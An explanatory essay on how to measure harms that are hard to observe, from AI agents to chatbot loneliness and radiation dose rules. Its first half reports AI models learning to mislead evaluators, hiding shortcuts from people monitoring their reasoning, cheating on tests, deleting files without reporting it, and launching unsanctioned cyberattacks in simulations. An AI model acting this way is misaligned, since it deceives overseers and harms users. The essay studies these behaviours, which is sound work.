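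Shared mistakes matter because the final estimate combines many results. Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that the next agent is scheming. Ten papers then report favourable results, each of which is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 2¹⁰, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how agents work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. This could happen even if reviewers could find no error in any of the papers.

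Some of the five reasons are stronger than others. An unexpected mistake can be easier to notice than a familiar one, and almost anyone who read that file name would see the problem. Agents that make research less expensive also make it less expensive to repeat experiments. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research "could" contain more errors than human research after review, and they do not count the errors in either. They cite developers' reports of bad behaviour on hard or impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so these figures are better evidence that models will take shortcuts than that people will miss them.

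They see two ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. The first is to train them on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill to carry over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing, and people who can't judge the new test won't know.

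The second is *scalable oversight*, which means helping people judge work that is too hard for them to judge directly. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until they narrow the dispute to one point that a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the smaller questions are easier than the original one. But some would still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Current methods also have no good way to recombine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

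### Approval without correctness

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models in ways that imitate human ratings, then asked 45 people to judge the models' work from before and after the training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers knew which answers were correct and paid the evaluators more for correct judgements.

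| Task | Source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | General preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of each program | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct than before. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards can abruptly change a model's behaviour, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the first row. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the kinds of simple tests that evaluators tried.

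The conditions favoured this result. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each reading question, but the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, not for human ratings, so it is not surprising that it learned to pass easy tests. But they had chosen this reward after watching how evaluators worked, and it matched an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as another evaluator's did.

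The experiment shows that ordinary training can widen the gap between approval and correctness when evaluators are rushed, but not how wide the gap is in current models, which are far more capable and were trained differently.

A more recent result comes from a Google training run that Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start and 36.4% by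 the end.

Anyone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any product. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google's researchers had a second way to identify shortcuts, so unlike the reviewers in the worked example, they could count the ones the model no longer mentioned.

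### Work that is cheap to check

The worked example depends on reviewers missing subtle errors, but for some work a checker misses almost none. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The program rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive it looks to a person. Training a model to pass this check produces more valid proofs, because the model has no other practical way to pass. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

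Bowkis and colleagues accept this. They call such tasks "crisp", and give as examples proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Code is a less certain example, since the programs in the 2024 experiment passed the simple tests but were still wrong. A program is easy to check only if someone has written thorough tests or specified exactly what it should do.

Much of what people ask of AI systems is somewhere in between. A translator can check a translation, and a cook will find out whether a recipe works. For such tasks, the case for hidden harm is weaker than Wentworth's argument suggests. It is stronger for advice whose results appear years later, and for judgements about whether another AI system is safe.

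### Tests that tell systems apart

More than a few models fail to get good results on safety tests, which one would not expect if models could hide all their faults. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, publishes results for many models on 17 safety tests. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeats each version five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

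| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, and a company can use it when choosing an agent. Gray Swan also keeps the test scenarios private, so developers cannot train on them, even by accident.

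The 0.8% is harder to interpret. It may be low partly because the model recognises tests better than its rivals do, which is possible even when the scenarios are unpublished. It also doesn't estimate how often the agent cheats in ordinary use, since real tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. If the rate were the same in ordinary use, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them.

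A model may also do well on one test but not on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, attempted cyberattacks outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, had the lowest cheating rate in the table. The later version may have improved, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. Either way, AISI's test gave an unfavorable result for a new model before its public release, which counts against the view that pre-release tests only reassure.

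Users find faults too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the complaints and rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Most of the reported events are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic ones.

The complaints are also mostly about faults that a user would notice. They include 622 reports of destructive actions, such as deleted files, but only 15 of backdoors, which are secret ways into a program. Backdoors may be rare, or people may rarely find them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 better-documented cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In at least 25, the agent also tried to conceal something. These attempts were discovered, so concealment does not always work, but neither collection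 can show how often it succeeds.

### Planting errors

Reviewers can estimate how many errors they miss by planting some themselves. If they catch 10% of the subtle errors they planted and find five real ones in the same reports, there are probably about 50 real ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose such an exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them.

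The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly recognised when a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs was doing so. The detector did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

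## Can slow effects of AI on its users be measured?

Reviewers can estimate how many faults they miss in individual pieces of work by planting errors, but some harms may not show in any one piece. Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that a chatbot's replies can each be acceptable and still add up to harm. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read only that reply would probably approve it. But over many conversations the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider any others.

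Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook slow harms. First, these harms attract little notice, because a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no record that anyone can copy and inspect, as a dangerous answer does. Second, the cause is uncertain, since someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already becoming isolated. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and compared with what, while a test of single answers usually has a clear target.

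They say they have not shown that such harm occurs. Advice is supposed to change people, and a chatbot that remembers a user's fears could use them to give better help. They also cite a study of social media in which heavier use went with better mood for some teenagers, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest. Their argument therefore supports measuring slow effects but gives no reason to expect that they will be bad.

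### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

The new version generally did well on tests with prepared questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk, but no test in the release process measured it, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.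 OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

The A/B test had a comparison group, which most AI evaluations lack, but it measured the wrong outcome. It recorded whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the flattery worse. Approval was a surrogate, like the extra heartbeats that flecainide suppressed, and both surrogates improved while the outcomes they stood for got worse.

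After the release, OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they saw the problem clearly. The fault had passed every formal test but lasted only a few days in public, which supports the view that serious faults become obvious. But the change was abrupt, and users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month for two years, each version would have seemed much like the last. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company relied too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and nobody knows how many of them acted on bad advice from the update.

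### Counting users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. It gave only percentages, so the numbers of users in the last column of this table are based on the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that month.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
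|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some users more than once. The numbers are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI warns. Suppose 0.04% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company's detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others. It would then flag about 0.07% of all users, and more than half of those would be false alarms.

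Even accurate figures would not show whether ChatGPT harms anyone. Some people plan suicide in any given week, with or without chatbots, and the figure counts only those who mention it to ChatGPT. Suppose that half of the users who are planning suicide mention it. The 0.15% then implies that 0.30% of users are planning suicide. If the share would have been 0.25% without ChatGPT, the chatbot has put 400,000 more people in danger. If it would have been 0.35%, the chatbot has helped 400,000 people out of danger. OpenAI would observe the same 0.15% in both cases and would need a comparison group to distinguish them.

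OpenAI also estimated that its newest model gave unwanted replies 65 to 80% less often in such conversations. That is probably a real improvement, but the estimate doesn't cover what happened to the users afterwards. The company has since said that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is "a difficult, long-term challenge".

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two attempts to measure whether AI makes programmers faster. In both, experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each one.

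In the first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time by about 20%. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and METR thought it likely that developers were getting more out of AI by early 2026. The developers' mistake about the direction of the effect is still instructive, because they were skilled, they did the work themselves and the effect was immediate.

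METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers now took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but selection bias was a more serious reason for METR to distrust the results. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

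Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is 23%, but the study would measure 16% if the developer held back half of the second group, and 5% if the developer held back all of it. METR concluded that this kind of selection probably made its estimates understate the benefit.

The same problem could hide a harm. If some people become so dependent on AI that they won't give it up for a few weeks, they won't volunteer for a study that asks them to, and researchers will measure the effect only on everyone else. Wide adoption can therefore leave researchers without a comparison group even if some people still don't use AI, because those people are no longer similar to the users. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign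 each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but this would probably put off more volunteers, and the study would have less statistical power.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers have measured some slow effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether chatbots could gradually change people's opinions without their knowledge. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

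Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The small covert effect is good evidence against the large effect many people feared. One likely reason the effect was small is that few people often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the result may not carry over to a subject that a user raises every evening, such as an unhappy marriage.

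The result does not rule out a small effect. With about 1,050 people per group, a simple comparison of averages has a standard error of √(2 ÷ 1,050), or about 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, though researchers can narrow it by adjusting for people's initial opinions. If the shift of one percentage point is real, it would change the answers of a million people in a country with 100 million users.

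The comparison with the open conversation also depends on when researchers measure the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again months after an AI had openly tried to persuade them. The effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would remain. Nobody yet knows whether opinions that shift slowly last longer.

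### Chatbots and loneliness

Many people talk to chatbots for company, and it is unclear whether this relieves loneliness or deepens it. It seems to help in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, college students who spent six weeks using a chatbot designed to support well-being felt better than students who did not have it.

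A person can feel relief after a conversation without becoming less lonely in general. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 first-year university students either texted another student every day, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison may have favoured the human partners, because the students who texted each other had briefly met in person first. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

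Surveys over longer periods have found worse results for chatbot users. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. 404 Media reports that people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Those who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to spending less time with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. That survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. For example, a person who loses a friend may well become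 unhappy and talk to a chatbot more.

Even a randomised trial can leave this question open. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different topics for four weeks. On average the participants became slightly less lonely, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, but time spent was not randomised, so it may not have been the cause. Li and colleagues note that an updated report on the trial found no significant effect of the versions or topics. People used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, which may be too little to have an effect.

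*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had failed to catch. The study divided 1,364 people into four groups. For three weeks, three of the groups discussed personal problems with an AI, which agreed with people in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. The fourth group had no AI. People with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral AI group, but they spent as much time with other people and felt no worse emotionally.

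A loss of 0.19 points is too small for most people to notice, let alone attribute to a chatbot. The estimate is also uncertain, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep. But the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not learn what a user wanted to hear. Users probably would not choose to avoid the agreeable version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

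The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The trial detected no change in their working time, emotional state or broader well-being.

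An increase in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 54th, but it could still matter across a large population. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that the loneliest 15.9% of people need help. If AI use made everyone lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would rise to 18.4%, or 2.5 million more people per 100 million users.

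That calculation relies on an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants knew whether they had given up AI and may have guessed what the researchers expected. They also had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the trial missed the people most attached to it, as METR's did. The difference in loneliness was larger two weeks after the trial, at 0.16, but by then 76% of the two-week group and only 66% of the one-day group were still answering. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, dropout may explain some of that difference.

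Together, the trials make a large effect on the average user over a few weeks look unlikely, but they do not show what happens over years. Zhao and colleagues found a bigger benefit from stopping among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as one would expect if the harm builds up. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

A person can also lose a skill by handing it over to a machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in a 2025 study of colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done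 without AI in the three months after.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A doctor who does ten examinations without AI in a week would expect to find adenomas in about two patients instead of three, and chance alone often makes that much difference. Patients whose adenomas were missed would have no symptoms from them for years.

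It is less clear that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomise the doctors or include a comparison group of centres without AI. The number of examinations at the four centres also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even when they used AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, so the later patients may have had fewer of them, or working conditions may have got worse. However, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

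Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. To find out, a hospital group could introduce the system at its centres in random order and keep measuring how well doctors do without it. Patients would also need to know the overall effect, because a system that finds more cancers whenever it is on could be worth some loss of skill.

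### How Facebook reached the colleges

Events sometimes create a comparison group without an experiment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years, before it admitted the general public. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this gradual spread to estimate how the site affected students. They matched the dates it reached 775 colleges to a national survey of students' health that began before Facebook existed.

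Colleges that got Facebook early, such as Harvard, differed from the others in many ways, so comparing their students directly would have been misleading. The researchers compared changes instead:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges that did not).

Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 22% to 23% at one that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect of Facebook is 3 − 1, or 2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that depression would have risen equally at both colleges without Facebook, but not that it started at the same level. Nobody can observe directly whether that assumption is true, but researchers can check whether depression followed similar trends at both colleges beforehand.

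Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 47th, a change that students and campus doctors would probably not have noticed. The researchers estimated that the effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. Their evidence suggested that students felt worse because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

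The result appeared 18 years after Facebook opened, by which time billions of people used it. It also concerns a simple website that college students visited on computers, not the social media that teenagers now carry on their phones. The method works only while some colleges have access and others don't. If Facebook had opened to everyone on the same day, researchers could have learned from the survey only that students' mental health changed after 2004, and they couldn't have separated the site's effect from the effects of everything else that happened.

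### Finding a comparison group for AI

ChatGPT opened to the public almost all at once in November 2022, which left few chances to compare people who had access with people who did not. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 provides one such comparison, but it lasted only about a month, too short to reveal a slow effect. Comparing schools or employers is more promising, because they adopt AI at different times and often keep records for years. However, they do not choose those times at random, and students whose school has no AI can use it at home.

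AI companies could do better by creating the delay themselves. When a company adds a feature such as memory of past conversations, it could give the feature to a random group of users a year late and ask both groups the same questions about their lives. By a calculation like the one for the pill trial, it would need about 157,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a tenth of the estimate for loneliness. Most university researchers could not recruit that many people, but both groups together would be less than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. For a rare outcome, such as a 10% rise in signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% of users, the company would need about 1.1 million people per group.

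Such an experiment would measure the effect of one feature, not of AI as a whole, and some users would get the feature from a rival company. It would also have to avoid OpenAI's mistake of measuring only approval. Li and colleagues warn that following people's lives requires sensitive information that a company could misuse. They recommend collecting as little of it as possible and asking for consent.

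Researchers without access to a company's users can vary the dose instead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with people, and followed those people over 20 daily sessions. If an outcome gets steadily worse as the dose rises, the model is probably the cause, even if everyone in the study uses AI. Trials like Zhao's can also restore a comparison group for a few weeks, and higher pay might attract some people who would otherwise refuse.

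These designs all compare one group of people with another, so they miss any effect that both groups share. A student who gives up AI for two weeks still has classmates who ask a chatbot for help instead of asking her. If AI makes a whole campus less sociable, she will be lonelier too, and the comparison will understate the harm. Researchers could detect this effect only by comparing whole campuses, as the Facebook study did, and they would have to start before every campus had changed.

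## How should rules treat effects too small or too uncertain to observe?

Governments often have to decide what to permit before anyone has measured its effects, and sometimes when nobody could ever measure them. Radiation regulators have faced this problem for decades. X-ray machines, nuclear reactors and some rocks give off ionising radiation, which damages DNA and can cause cancer. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki who received high doses clearly had more cancer than those who received low ones. But most people who work at a nuclear plant or live near one receive so little radiation that nobody can tell from their cancer rates whether it harms them.

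### 500 deaths on paper

The *sievert* is a unit of radiation dose that allows for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. People receive about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert (millisieverts, or mSv) a year on average from natural sources, and a chest X-ray adds about 0.1 mSv. To estimate the effect of small doses, regulators use the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, puts the extra risk of a fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert. If 1 million people receive 10 mSv each, then

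extra deaths = people × dose × risk per sievert = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500.

No study could pick out these deaths. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026. So about 200,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway. If researchers compared the million with a million similar people who had received no extra dose, chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 570, and the study would have only a 14% chance of detecting the extra deaths. To raise that chance to 80%, researchers would have to follow about 10 million people in each group until nearly all had died. The groups would also have to be almost identical in other ways. If smoking raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer by 15 percentage points,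 an extra 3,300 smokers in one group would add as many deaths as the radiation.

The linear model therefore has to extrapolate from higher doses. Among the bomb survivors, cancer deaths rise in proportion to the dose down to about 100 mSv, and below that the evidence is too noisy to show whether they still do. The true risk could be lower than the model implies, because cells repair damaged DNA and may do so better when the damage arrives slowly. The 5% figure already includes an allowance for this. A few scientists believe that low doses are good for people, an idea called *hormesis*, but in 2021 the commission found no compelling evidence for it and rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model.

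A threshold, meaning a dose below which there is no risk, is also hard to defend. The commission's staff have argued that one could exist only if repair were perfect at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no damage. A 2020 analysis that the commission cites concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, the dose in the example. The 500 deaths may be real, or there may be fewer or none, and we could not find out which by counting cancers among the million people.

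### Attributing effects and inferring risks

In a 2012 report, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) distinguished *attributing* illnesses that have already occurred to radiation from *inferring* a risk, which means making a conditional estimate of what may occur. A doctor can attribute a severe skin burn to radiation if the dose was high enough and other causes are unlikely. A doctor can't do this for an individual cancer, but researchers can attribute a rise in cancer across a population to radiation if the rise is large enough to stand out.

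UNSCEAR concluded that nobody can reliably attribute a rise in illness to radiation doses near the natural background. It therefore advised against multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people to estimate how many will fall ill. That method predicts 500 deaths whether a million people each receive 10 mSv or a billion people each receive 0.01 mSv. The second dose is about what a person receives from nature in a day and a half. The linear model is most speculative at doses that low, so reporting those 500 deaths as a finding would be misleading.

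However, UNSCEAR accepted that health authorities may need such projections to compare options, provided that they apply the method consistently, allow for the uncertainty and treat the deaths as notional. An official who refuses to multiply at all is in effect putting the number at zero, which has no better evidence behind it than the projection. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the linear model is right and a 40% chance that the dose is harmless should expect 300 deaths. That figure is unsuitable for a headline but reasonable to use when deciding how much to spend on shielding.

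### What 310,000 nuclear workers show

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) has extended direct evidence to lower doses. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported on 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Employers had recorded each worker's dose, often for decades. Of the 103,553 workers who had died, 28,089 died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). A gray is a measure of absorbed energy and is practically the same as a sievert for the radiation in this study.

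Few workers received anything near a whole gray. The average dose was roughly 20 thousandths of a gray (milligrays), so the result implies that radiation raised the average worker's cancer death rate by about 1%. That would be 250 to 300 of the 28,089 deaths. Among workers who received less than 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray was roughly twice as large as in the full group, but less precise. There was no sign of a threshold at 100 milligrays.

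Critics note that the researchers did not have individual records of smoking or of medical scans, which can give a person as much radiation as a career in the industry. These gaps would inflate the result only if workers with higher doses at work also smoked more or had more scans. Leaving out lung cancer, which smoking would affect most, changed the estimate only modestly. This makes smoking less likely to explain the result but doesn't rule it out, because smoking causes other cancers too. Critics also question the early dose records, although the association was stronger among workers hired later, when the measurements were better. The 90% interval is narrower than the usual 95% interval, which would run from about 22% to 82% and still exclude zero.

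INWORKS makes a threshold near 100 mSv much less plausible. It provides little evidence about a single dose of 10 mSv, and less about 0.01 mSv.

### The American proposal of 2026

For about 50 years, American rules have limited radiation doses and also required that doses within the limits be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The annual limits are 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the order's claim that they "lack sound scientific basis" and require plants to guard against radiation below naturally occurring levels.

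The complaint about nature is weak if Parfit is right that existing harm does not excuse adding more. But the complaint does show that the added risk is small compared with one that people accept without much thought.

The commission kept the linear model as the best available, and found no scientific consensus on a dose below which there is no cancer risk. It rejected a "go/no-go" system, in which any dose under a limit would count as safe, because the evidence did not support one. But it proposed to remove ALARA from its rules entirely. It argued that inspectors and companies had stopped asking whether a reduction was reasonable and made every reduction they could.

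The replacement is a "graded approach", in which the required precautions increase with the expected dose. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) lists the steps for workers. Employers would still have to train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those who may receive more than 5 mSv. Workers could receive up to 100 mSv in one year if their five-year total stayed within 250 mSv. Employers could reject a further precaution if it cost too much for the dose it prevented. The commission gives $5,200 per *person-rem* (10 mSv to one person) as an example of a reasonable cost.

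This price depends on the linear model. At 5% per sievert, one person-rem carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of death, so $5,200 per person-rem implies spending up to $10.4 million to prevent one death. At the same price, sparing a million people 10 mSv each would be worth $5.2 billion. The commission can therefore act on deaths that nobody will ever observe, and a company can use the price to work out when it may stop spending to reduce doses.

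Supporters think the rules lacked a stopping point. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was eliminating "unnecessary ambiguity" without changing the dose limits. McDermott's *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (2026) reports that the industry's trade association told the Associated Press companies would keep reducing doses. Companies have some reason to do so, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) asked the commission to go further and review the linear model again.

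Opponents see a contradiction in keeping the model while dropping the duty. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues that people will receive more radiation so that the industry can save money. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former government environmental staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that ALARA already allowed trade-offs, so the commission should improve it instead of abolishing it.

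There is no strict contradiction, because the linear model implies that every reduction in dose does some good, but not that every reduction is worth its cost. Lyman is right, though, that ALARA did not require reductions regardless of cost either, and the commission itself said so in 2021. The dispute is therefore mostly about what companies will do without the ALARA duty, which the linear model cannot predict.

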